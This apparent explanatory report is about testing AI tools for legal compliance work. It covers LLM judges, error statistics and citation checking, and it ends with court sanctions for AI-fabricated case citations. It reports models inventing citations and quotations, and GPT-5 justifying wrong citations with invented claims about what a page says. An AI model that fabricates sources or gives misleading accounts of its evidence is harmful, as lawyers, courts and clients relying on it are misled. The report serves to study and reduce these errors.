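| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.458 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.150 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | +0.492 | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | −0.108 | 22.5% | 35.8% |
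| o3 | 0.723 | −0.192 | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | +0.258 | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.742 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Five of the ten models leaned towards "compliant", some of them heavily. When o3 mini disagreed with the experts, it was almost always too generous. The other five leaned slightly the other way, so the direction varies by model and is worth measuring in each system. All ten models are from 2025 or earlier, and current models may behave differently.

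Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh. Its lean fell from 0.458 to 0.125, but its kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722. The harsh prompt lowered the scores without making the model better at telling good documents from bad ones.

They also ran GPT-4o on the same documents, giving it only the article's number and not the text, a comparison the hallucination studies did not make. Kappa fell to 0.654 and the lean rose to 0.583. Supplying the law helped this model, although much of the agreement remained without it.

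The experts' agreement with each other was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure. One credit-scoring document, for example, got scores of 1, 5 and 5. Two annotators, one strict and one generous, accounted for much of the disagreement, and alpha would be 0.786 without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.863 doesn't mean that it was more reliable than the experts, because the statistics differ and the model was compared with the experts' median. A median smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to match than any one person's scores.

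A fairer test is whether a model agrees more closely with the other experts than the expert it would replace does. On 60 of the excerpts, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed against all three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed against two, and the other seven models passed against none.

These results may overstate how well the models would do on real technical files. Each excerpt covers one article and was deliberately written with or without a violation, while a real file is much longer and its authors may have left out whatever looks bad.

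### Who grades the answers

Eight systems each gave 110 answers in each of two modes. That made 1,760 answers to grade, so Virgolin and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as an LLM judge to decide whether each answer met each criterion. A person reviewed 50 of its judgements and agreed with all of them. About half of the 50 were chosen because the judge had failed the answer or given different verdicts between runs. In two cases, the judge had given one "fail" and two "passes", and a different draw would have reduced agreement to 96%.

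The result is good, but the check was small. Fifteen of the 50 judgements concerned tone, and perfect agreement on the 35 about correctness is still compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 8%. The check also tested only whether the judge applied the criteria, which the judge was instructed never to question. It would have counted the judge's verdict on "not necessarily" as correct even if the answer key was doubtful.

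*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different outcome from an experiment in Poland. Three models took the 2025 qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides public procurement disputes. In the written part, candidates write a judgment on a set of facts, and to pass they need 50 points out of 100 and no cardinal errors. The official committee marked the three models' judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

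| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee: total | GPT-4o: total | Committee: use of legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o: use of legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three judgments, partly for citing irrelevant or nonexistent provisions. GPT-4o would have passed them all with high marks, and it rated the best judgment about the same as one the committee considered fit for disqualification. Its marks for language and style were close to the committee's on two of the three. Good legal prose may have misled GPT-4o, as it initially misled the committee.

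Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast. GPT-5.4 answered narrow questions about short texts, such as whether an answer mentioned the duties in Article 26. GPT-4o, an older model, had to award up to 30 points for the use of law across a whole judgment. No experiment has separated the effect of the model from that of the task.

Other evidence also supports narrow, task-specific criteria. In *SoK*, Nagl (2026) reviewed studies of automatic grading in law and concluded that task-specific marking schemes do the most to bring a model's grades closer to those of human graders. On four US law-school exams, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.66 to 0.80 with a plain prompt and at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's own marking scheme.

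A judge can also be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares an LLM judge with people on questions about statutes. They agreed on 88.3% of answers. The judge rejected 10.8% of all answers that people had accepted, and accepted only 0.9% that people had rejected. As a result, the system's accuracy was 62.1% when graded by the judge and 72.0% when graded by people. In *LexRubric* (2026), a judge agreed with legal experts on 79% of individual criteria. Agreement measured on someone else's test therefore can't be used to predict how a judge will do on a new one.

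Small judge errors matter most when the system is rarely wrong. Suppose a system gets 10 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the judge catches all 10 but also rejects 2% of the correct ones. The judge will report about 30 failures, of which about 20 are correct answers. People should review every reported failure and a random sample of passes, grading each answer before they see the judge's verdict.

Using several AI models as judges can make marking more accurate. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public-law exams, uses three from different developers. It cites a study in which combining three models gave marks closer to the experts' than the best single model did. Even when the judges agree, though, they may all have missed something.

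In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 models graded 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. The examiners largely agreed on two of the three questions. On the third, some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section, a case the official marking rules don't cover. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the other gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 scored them in or near the majority's range, and none matched the stricter examiner. A panel of such models would be consistently too lenient for a compliance team that treats a missing citation as a serious fault.

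Disagreement among experts is normal. Nagl describes a study in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 German practice exams with the model solution in front of them. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest marks for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average. In another German study, the spread was 2.94 points with a marking scheme and 5.25 without one.

A company should therefore have two experts independently mark the same sample of answers and report how often they agree. If the experts agree on 85% of criteria and a system appears to score 97%, part of that score probably comes from matching one expert's habits rather than the law.

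### How many cases

With 98 of 110 answers fully correct, the strict score is 89.1%. A different 110 questions of the same kind would have given a different figure. *Position* (2025) warns that the usual formula for error bars fails with fewer than a few hundred cases. For example, if a system gets everything right, the formula gives an error margin of zero. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which was one of the two methods that worked best on pass/fail data in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). The 95% Wilson interval for this score runs from about 82% to 94%, so the order of the top four systems means very little.

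Showing that errors are rare takes many test cases. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance that n independent cases contain no error is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. So if 299 cases produce no errors, the company can say with 95% confidence that the system's error rate is below 1%. If there are no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence.

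Even one error raises the requirement considerably:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Error rate below 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| Error rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The team has to fix the number of cases in advance. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. A perfect score on all 110 challenge questions would show only that the error rate is below about 2.7%.

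The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the real work. Ten versions of a question about one clause provide much less information than ten questions about different clauses, and 299 easy lookups don't test how well the system handles exception chains. Questions that developers used to improve the system don't count toward the sample.

An error rate that sounds low for one clause can be unacceptable for a whole document. If a system reads each clause correctly 98% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 50 clauses is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. If errors cluster, as they did in the GDPR tests, that figure would be somewhat lower. To have a 95% chance of an error-free document, the system would need to read each clause correctly about 99.9% of the time, and confirming that would take 2,995 test cases without an error. Few companies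 will run such a test, so people have to check the output for long documents.

### The cost of each kind of error

Accuracy counts a false "compliant" and a false "non-compliant" equally, but they rarely cost the same. In an invented example, a company checks 1,000 cases, of which 100 are real breaches. A missed breach costs €50,000 on average in fines and repairs, and a false alarm costs €500 in staff time.

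| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches wrongly called compliant | 5 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Compliant cases wrongly called breaches | 90 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 96.2% |
| Cost of missed breaches | €250,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Cost of false alarms | €45,000 | €9,000 |
| Total cost of errors | €295,000 | €1,009,000 |

System B makes fewer than half as many errors as System A but costs more than three times as much. System A produces 72 more false alarms and misses 15 fewer breaches, so it is cheaper whenever a missed breach costs more than 4.8 (72 ÷ 15) times as much as a false alarm. The company only has to decide whether the ratio of these two costs is clearly above or below 4.8, so it doesn't need precise figures for either.

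Given these costs, a case is worth reviewing when p × €50,000 is more than (1 − p) × €500, where p is the probability of a breach. This is true for any p above about 1%. A system tuned for overall accuracy would approve many cases above that level. A model's stated confidence is a poor estimate of p, so the company should use breach rates from its own past cases.

If nine out of ten warnings are false alarms, staff may stop reading them carefully. A false "non-compliant" finding that halts a product launch costs far more than €500.

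Testers therefore have to report the two error rates separately and measure each on its own sample. To show that a system misses fewer than 1% of breaches, they need to test it on 299 breaches without a miss. If only one case in ten is a breach, a random sample would need nearly 3,000 cases to include that many. Collecting or writing extra breaches for the test takes less effort, but the overall accuracy then no longer reflects performance on ordinary work.

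### When to retest

The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, prompt, search software or document collection. It should also test on a regular schedule, perhaps monthly, to catch gradual changes in performance that would otherwise go unnoticed.

A retest should use the same questions and compare the results question by question. If a change to the system had no real effect, and each result that changed was equally likely to improve or get worse, six changed results would all be worse only once in 64 times. A retest in which six results get worse and none improve is therefore worth investigating, even though the total score might fall by only five points.

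When the law changes, testers have to update the answer key before they retest a system. Two of the ten questions that systems failed most often in the challenge rest on provisions that the July amendment changed. One is about Article 10(5), and the other is about high-risk systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. If the key to a question has changed, old results on that question can't be compared with new ones.

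Nagl recommends keeping the LLM judge on the same version, since an update to the judge can look like a change in the system being tested. Before each retest, the team can also check the judge against a set of answers that experts have already marked.

Between tests, experts also have to mark a random sample of real outputs. Marking thirty a month gives 300 in ten months, which is enough to support the 1% claim if none contains an error and the system has not changed during that time.

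## Checking citations and quotations before anyone signs

Test results measure a system's average performance, but a compliance officer signs one particular document, and its citations may still be wrong. Six checks cover most of the risk, and ordinary software can do several of them. The third check uses the term "pincite", which means the exact page or paragraph a citation points to.

| Check | Example of a failure | Who can do it |
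|---|---|---|
| 1. The source exists | The draft cites Article 26(14) of the AI Act, but the article ends at paragraph 12 | A program with a complete index |
| 2. The name and number match | The draft calls Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 the GDPR, but that is the number of the AI Act | A program |
| 3. The pincite is right | The draft cites Article 26(5) for the log duty in Article 26(6) | A program if the draft quotes the text, otherwise a reader |
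| 4. The quotation is verbatim | The draft has "should" where the source has "must" | A program |
| 5. The passage supports the claim | The draft cites the log duty for a duty to send logs to a regulator | A reader |
| 6. The provision is in force | The draft applies the log duty to a hiring tool in December 2026 | A program can compare dates, but a reader has to apply any transitional rules |

This order saves time, since nobody needs to look for a page in a case that doesn't exist. Before starting, someone should confirm the version of the source file, because an outdated citation can pass the first five checks if they are done against an old copy.

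Asking a model whether a provision is still in force is a poor substitute for the sixth check. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), an audit of models on Indian law, reports a high-confidence error rate of up to 31.7% and links it to amended statutes. For court decisions, the reader also must check whether a later court has overruled them. CourtListener, a large free database of US opinions, doesn't record that.

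### Matching quotations exactly

Exact string matching looks for the quoted characters in the source and gives no credit for coming close. It works as follows:

1. The program extracts each quotation from the draft.
2. It evens out differences in layout, such as line breaks, double spaces and curly quotation marks, in both the draft and the source. It leaves words and numbers alone.
3. It searches the cited clause for the quotation.
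4. If the quotation isn't there, it searches the rest of the document, which can reveal a wrong clause number.

The wheelbase rule from the Formula SAE rulebook shows the effect of one changed word.

| | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The vehicle must have a minimum wheelbase of 1525 mm | |
| Draft 1 | The vehicle must have a minimum wheelbase of 1525 mm | Found |
| Draft 2 | The vehicle should have a minimum wheelbase of 1525 mm | Not found |

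This change lowers the word-overlap score used in the recital tests only slightly, but the second draft fails exact matching. The program can then show the two versions side by side with the changed word marked.

People make such slips too. Liu and colleagues found a brief from before ChatGPT that misquoted a source's "jurisdiction of all" as "jurisdiction over all".

Some legitimate quotations fail the match because lawyers put square brackets around letters they have changed and three dots in place of words they have left out. A program can split the quotation at these marks and look for each piece, but a reader should still check the omitted words, which may include "not".

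A more serious weakness of exact matching is that a word-for-word quotation can still mislead. The Korean research-funding rules that Ju and Lee used include an article on joint projects with foreign partners. It requires an institution to get approval before using the project's funds differently from the original plan, except when the amount changes only because of exchange rates. If a draft quotes the requirement exactly but leaves out the exception, the quotation will pass the check, and the institution may apply for an approval it doesn't need.

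The program can reduce this risk by displaying the whole clause next to the quotation and highlighting words such as "unless", "except" and "provided that". That won't help if the exception is in another article. Matching also can't distinguish a sentence in a court's decision from one in a dissent.

### Attaching each claim to a rule

Checking is easier when the model has already stated which rule supports which claim. RefWalk, the system that Ju and Lee built for the Korean rules, requires this in its output format. The model has to write a structured file (in a format called JSON) in which each entry starts with the identifier of a retrieved article and lists the claims drawn from it. The instructions also ask for the paragraph number and any exceptions. For a question about changing the budget of a joint project, the output looks like this, in shortened form:

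| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Cost-Use Standards, Article 28 | Paragraph 5: a change from the original plan needs prior approval and an amended agreement. Exception: changes caused only by exchange rates |
| Cost-Use Standards, Article 73 | Paragraph 1(8): such changes are on the list of those that need prior approval, with the same exception |
| Answer | The institution needs approval for a change of plan, but not for a shortfall caused only by exchange rates |

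A program can rule out invented article numbers by rejecting any identifier that isn't among the supplied passages, but this check doesn't show whether the claims follow from the cited article. The final answer is also ordinary prose, so the model can add claims there that none of the entries supports.

Ju and Lee measured the format's effect by testing two open models with and without it on the same retrieved passages. Without the format, the models wrote freely and listed their sources on the last line. Precision here is the share of cited articles that were on the reference list, and recall is the share of articles on the reference list that the model cited.

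| Model and format | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, sources listed at the end | 40.0% | 51.1% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, claims attached to rules | 57.1% | 46.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, sources listed at the end | 57.0% | 56.3% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, claims attached to rules | 68.0% | 53.6% | 54.9% |

With the format, both models cited fewer wrong articles but also missed more of the right ones. Even in the better result, about a third of the citations were wrong, and the scoring counts a citation as correct if it gives the right article but the wrong paragraph. When Ju and Lee also required the exact paragraph wherever the reference list gave one, the larger model's F1 score fell from 54.9% to 38.1%. The third check is therefore still necessary.

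The alternative is to write the answer first and have a second step find a source for each statement. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches, mostly with a small Llama model, and recommends adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes work. In its human evaluation, the cited evidence supported every claim in 78% of answers when citations were added afterwards and in 69% when the model cited as it wrote. Citations that were invented or outside the reference collection appeared in 37% of answers with citations added afterwards, compared with 41% when the model cited as it wrote.

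This conflicts less with RefWalk's results than it seems. Ju and Lee compared two formats that a model writes in one pass, neither of which includes a separate search for sources. Saxena and colleagues also found that citing while writing was more precise than citing afterwards on a fact-checking task. It scored 94% for correctness, compared with 75%, but covered only 27% of the expected sources, compared with 74%. Those figures should be treated with caution because they seem inconsistent. A correctness score of 94% would require a recall of at least 89%, and the paper defines coverage almost exactly as it defines recall. None of the four datasets was about regulations.

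For compliance work, I would have the model cite the rule behind each claim as it writes, then run a second step to find unsupported statements. A citation added afterwards needs a closer check, because the search may return a passage on the same subject that doesn't support the statement.

### How well a searching agent finds errors

In May 2026 Liu and colleagues at Princeton published LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 short texts for testing whether AI can find bad citations. A thousand of the texts are excerpts from US appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI-written filings became common. The researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 texts are AI-written statements of what a case decided, and when the researchers checked them by hand, they found only 42 correct.

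The tests covered 390 of the texts. The best system was GPT-5 working as an agent, choosing its own next step, such as looking up a citation, searching an opinion or searching the web. The table gives the share of each type of error that it found (its recall).

| Error type | Example | GPT-5's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", which leads to no case | 100% |
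| Mismatched case name | *Boone v. Vinson* with the reference for *Cinel v. Connick* | 97.1% |
| Incorrect pincite | Page 511 instead of page 514 | 18.2% |
| Verbatim misquote | "resides within those exclusions" instead of "falls within those carve-outs" | 82.6% |
| Content misrepresentation | A holding about parole officials that names the wrong law as its basis | 84.0% |

Overall, GPT-5 found 82.8% of the real errors (its recall), but only 47.6% of its warnings pointed to a real error (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 60.5%. For every 100 real errors, the agent would find about 83 and raise about 91 false alarms. Without the search tools, GPT-5's recall was 63.1% and its F1 score was 51.1%.

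The overall recall is probably a little too high. The average of the figures in the table, weighted by the number of errors of each type, is about 78%. The difference may be due to the scoring method, which counts warnings that match an error, so two warnings about the same error can count twice.

False alarms would also make up a larger share of the warnings in ordinary work than in the benchmark, where about a quarter of the citations contain an error. The agent raised roughly 30 false alarms per 100 correct citations. In a document with 100 citations, five of them wrong, it would find about four of the errors and raise about 28 false alarms. Someone would have to check all 32 warnings and would still miss one error.

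Many false alarms came from gaps in the free database. The test texts included 129 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 24.0% of them, and Qwen3.5-27B flagged 65.9%. GPT-5 did better because it often looked elsewhere, for example by finding a court document on the web that mentioned the same citation. A program that does the first check should therefore report "not found in this database" and let a person decide whether the citation is wrong.

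Limited access also explains most of the poor result on pincites. The official page numbers of US cases come from commercial publishers, and free copies usually lack them. According to Liu and colleagues, commercial databases charge up to $100 per query. In statutes and technical standards, the paragraph numbers are part of the text, so anyone with a legitimate copy can check them.

The agent was also slow, averaging 16.9 steps per excerpt even though the typical excerpt had only two citations. In 36.7% of the tests it reached the limit of 30 steps, and a quarter of the errors it missed were ones it hadn't checked by then. It often repeated searches that had already failed. The longest brief in the collection has more than 1,000 citations, which would take around 5,000 steps at the same pace. Newer models may search more efficiently, but the same page numbers will still be missing.

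### When the checker has the right page

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) removed the access problem by giving models the text of the cited page. It used about 2,750 citations from US court opinions and briefs. In some, Verma replaced the case with an unrelated one. In others, Verma changed only the page number, so the model received a different page of the right case.

The fourteen model set-ups caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The true wrong-page figures may be slightly higher, because some substituted pages may have supported the claim by chance.

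In one example, a brief quotes a court as saying that statements "must be analyzed in context", but the substituted page is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrongly said that the page "explicitly says" something similar. About two-thirds of GPT-5's explanations for accepting wrong pages contained an invented statement of this kind, which a reviewer who reads only the explanation could easily believe.

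Simple string matching would have caught many of these errors. Most of the altered citations came with a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words weren't on the page. String matching should therefore run before any model assesses a citation. The checking model can also copy out the words it finds to support the claim, and the program can confirm that they are on the page, but a reader still has to decide whether they are enough to support it.

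Telling the models to check the page more strictly helped them catch more wrong pages, but it also made them reject more valid citations. In court opinions, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning went from catching 48.5% of wrong pages to 66.3%, and from rejecting 15.6% of valid citations to 22.6%. With the original prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 4.1% of valid citations but caught just 36.5% of wrong pages.

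Models do much better when asked whether anything in a document supports a claim. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of New York court decisions and 3,396 short claims about them. The text supported some claims, contradicted others and didn't mention the rest. Gemini 3 Flash classified 97% of the claims correctly, but it may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to prepare the data and probably to write the claims.

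Claims absent from the source were the hardest to judge. The seven models accepted 15.4% of these claims as supported, compared with 4.3% of contradicted claims. One absent claim described a conviction for leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt. The decision gives only the section number of the traffic law, and many models filled in the rest from memory. The description is accurate, so a lawyer might accept it too. But because readers won't find it in the decision, the draft should also cite the traffic law.

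### The cost of checking everything

Checking every citation is worthwhile when it takes less time than missed errors would be expected to waste. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses this rule in an experiment with an AI reviewer. Checking all nine figures in a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 600 minutes, so a full check is worthwhile when more than 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error.

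Suppose a compliance document has 40 citations, each takes five minutes to check, and a missed error leads to 40 hours of extra work. Checking them all takes 200 minutes, which saves time on average if the chance that the document contains an error is above 200 ÷ 2,400, or 8.3%. GPT-5.1 hallucinated case citations from memory at a rate of 6.57%. At that rate, the chance would be about 93% if errors were independent. If only one citation in a thousand were wrong, it would be about 4%, and a full check would save time only if a missed error led to more than about 85 hours of work. A fine or a court sanction can easily cost more than 85 hours of work.

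Having a program do the mechanical checks shortens the five minutes and gives the reader more time to judge whether the passage supports the claim. Spot checks are a weak substitute for checking every citation, even when they are well chosen. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* chose its first lookup about twice as well as chance, but it caught only 32% of the defective drafts with one lookup and 48% with three. It caught all of them with all nine lookups. A reader who doesn't have time to check everything should start with the citations that decide whether the company complies.

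### Whether reviewers notice errors

The direct evidence on human reviewers comes mostly from medicine. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed the notes. But speech-recognition errors often produce odd words that attract attention, so they are probably easier to catch than a wrong legal basis in a fluent sentence.

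A smaller study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, is closer to the problem. It describes an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the passage, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. One passage is very little evidence, but it suggests the reviewer should know the subject well. The doctors also knew the facts of the case, whereas a compliance reviewer may never have read the cited clause.

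Trying hard may not be enough either. Colin Holbrook, who studied people's decisions in simulated drone strikes with advice from an AI, told Scientific American that the participants were "really trying" but would have killed many innocent people in a real situation. People may become more careful after they encounter errors. In a survey of 380 law students in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, those who had already met a fabricated citation said they checked more often, though the survey didn't measure whether they did.

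Omissions are especially hard to catch because a reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the page. *For the record* reports that clinicians have this difficulty, and AI reviewers have it too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. In all seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information. The experiment didn't measure false alarms, which would also add up when several systems check the same text.

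Software can help people check a draft. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes software that shows the reviewer possible omissions and unsupported claims in a summary of witness testimony. A compliance reviewer can do something similar by hand, reading the source and listing its conditions and exceptions before looking for each one in the draft.

None of these studies measured how many errors compliance staff catch in AI drafts. A company can test its usual reviewers by giving them copies of old documents with planted errors, including a shortened quotation and a missing exception. If they find six out of ten errors, a second signature from someone who checks the same way may add little.

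## Court sanctions and other liability for errors that got through

When an error gets past every check, the person who signed the document is usually held responsible. Most public examples come from courts, where opposing lawyers have a reason to look up each citation and judges publish their decisions.

### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer must make a reasonable inquiry before signing. In *Park v. Kim*, a federal appeals court held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they cite, and so confirm that they exist.

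*Oregon AI Sanction*, by Vaquill, a company that sells access to US law, quotes a June 2026 Ninth Circuit decision, *Lnu v. Blanche*, that placed the breach of duty "at the point of signing and filing". It therefore generally makes no difference whether a person or a program invented a cited case.

Lawyers remain responsible for checking AI work even when they delegate the task. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the Sixth Circuit criticised a lawyer for relying on "staff" rather than an attorney to supervise AI work. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) makes the same point in its title.

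A judge who finds a breach can impose a sanction, a penalty for misconduct in the case. The sanction may be a fine, an order to pay the other side's legal fees, rejection of the brief, or loss of the case. The judge can also refer the lawyer to the body that issues law licences.

### From *Mata* to the orders of late 2026

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in June 2023. Two lawyers for an injured airline passenger used ChatGPT for legal research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by the citations and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer yes. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000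 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

| Date | Case or court | Money | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | *Mata v. Avianca*, New York | $5,000 | Letters to the client and the judges |
| February 2025 | *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, Wyoming | $5,000 across three lawyers | The lawyer who drafted the filing lost permission to appear in the case |
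| May 2025 | *Lacey v. State Farm*, California | $31,100 from two firms | The court struck the briefs |
| July 2025 | *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, Florida | $85,567.75 | Dismissal of four cases, which the plaintiffs could refile |
| December 2025 and March 2026 | *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon | $110,204.38 | Permanent dismissal of the plaintiffs' claims |
| March 2026 | *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Sixth Circuit | $30,000 plus the opponents' fees | Referral to the chief judge for possible discipline |
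| June 2026 | *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit | $2,500 each | Six-month suspension from practice before the court |
| September 2026 | Federal court, Massachusetts | Up to $10,000 | The judge barred the lawyer from the case |
| October 2026 | Federal court, New York | Nearly $39,000 | A sanction that ended the case |
| November 2026 | Federal court, Delaware | $3,000 sanctions on two of three lawyers | A finding that all three broke conduct rules |

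The amounts haven't risen steadily. In October 2026, the Oregon total was still the largest of any US case, while other courts were imposing sanctions of a few thousand dollars.

*Couvrette* was a family dispute over a winery. The plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs that contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight false quotations from real sources. The judge applied the rates that Oregon's Court of Appeals had set a few days earlier, $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation, which came to $15,500. The opponents' legal fees added $94,704.38, for a total of $110,204.38, though some news reports put the total at about $109,700.

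The judge also dismissed the claims of the client, Joanne Couvrette, without deciding whether they had merit. She had been seeking $12 million, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. The judge found that she shared responsibility, because nobody had rebutted evidence that she had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself. Her lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, later told the court that he had never used AI. He hadn't paid the fine by June 2026, and the plaintiffs have appealed.

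Timothy Murphy, the local lawyer in *Couvrette*, had to pay 15% of the fees although he hadn't written or signed the briefs. Brigandi wasn't licensed in Oregon, so he needed a local lawyer who would take a meaningful part in the case, but Murphy left the work to him. The Delaware judge was more lenient with the local lawyer. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that this lawyer had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors anyway.

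In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact in the briefs for three appeals. It ordered the two lawyers to say who had written the briefs, whether they had used AI, and how they had checked the citations. The lawyers refused to answer and called the order void. The court fined them $15,000 each without establishing whether AI was involved.

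Even specialists can misread a short order. Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals*, a law firm's summary of the decision, gives the fine as $45,000. The order requires each lawyer to pay $15,000 for "all three appeals", so the firm may have multiplied by three a figure that already covered all of them. With the opponents' fees of $26,315.09, the actual total for the two lawyers is $56,315.09.

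In the New York case, the judge ended the case by ruling against the lawyer's side because of his false AI citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the nearly $39,000 went to the lawyers who uncovered the problem, after he gave them the "runaround" when they tried to collect. The Massachusetts order followed three filings with "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

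### England, and judges' own errors

In the leading English decision, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), the High Court dealt with two cases together. In the first, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim, and an earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. In the second, a claim for about £89 million against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist. The client had used AI to do the research, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking it.

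The court referred the lawyers to their professional regulators. It held that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt of court, which can lead to prison, but decided not to start proceedings. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent such errors, so responsibility in England now extends beyond the person who signs. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counted 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases by late October 2026.

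Judges have made the same mistakes. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors. The New Jersey opinion attributed invented quotations to real cases. The Mississippi order named people who weren't parties to the case and misquoted the state law under review. Each judge later told the US Senate that a junior member of his staff had used an AI tool and that the draft had gone out before the usual review.

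The Mississippi error most resembles ordinary compliance work of these cases, because the text of the law was part of the case and anyone could have checked the quotation against it. Such errors may become more common. ComplexDiscovery cites a Northwestern University study that found more than 60% of federal judges use AI tools in their work.

### Inventing a case and misreading one

Most of these sanctions concern court cases that a model invented when it had no source text to work from. A model that is given the text of a regulation is more likely to misrepresent it than to invent a source, and courts also punish misrepresentation.

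Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the main public database of these decisions and labels each error by type. In a list of 50 decisions from 9 to 23 January 2026, Charlotin marked 47 as involving a fabricated authority or exhibit, 17 a misrepresented one and 10 a false quotation. A case can have several labels.

Of the 17 misrepresentation cases, 16 also involved fabrication. Misrepresentation may be caught mostly when a citation that leads nowhere makes the judge or the opponent read everything else closely. That is likelier than the other explanation, that lawyers who misrepresent cases nearly always invent some as well. If that is right, many filings that misrepresent real cases but invent none probably go unnoticed.

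One citation in *Whiting* had both faults. The brief cited "Jones v. Hamilton Cnty." for the claim that people without a lawyer can't be penalised under a certain statute, but the reference led to an unrelated case about unfair competition. A real decision with nearly the same name upheld a penalty against someone without a lawyer, so correcting the reference would have left the brief citing a case that contradicted it. The brief also cited a section of the Tennessee Code that the judges couldn't find.

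In other cases, lawyers misquoted or misused real authorities. The appeal court in *Williams v. Honl* (2026) struck a brief containing false quotations and legal claims "falsely attributed to existing cases". It also refused a corrected version, because the lawyer had rewritten so much that the other side would have had to answer a new brief. The Eastern District of Pennsylvania demanded explanations from two lawyers whose authorities didn't support their arguments, came from the wrong jurisdictions or included inaccurate quotations.

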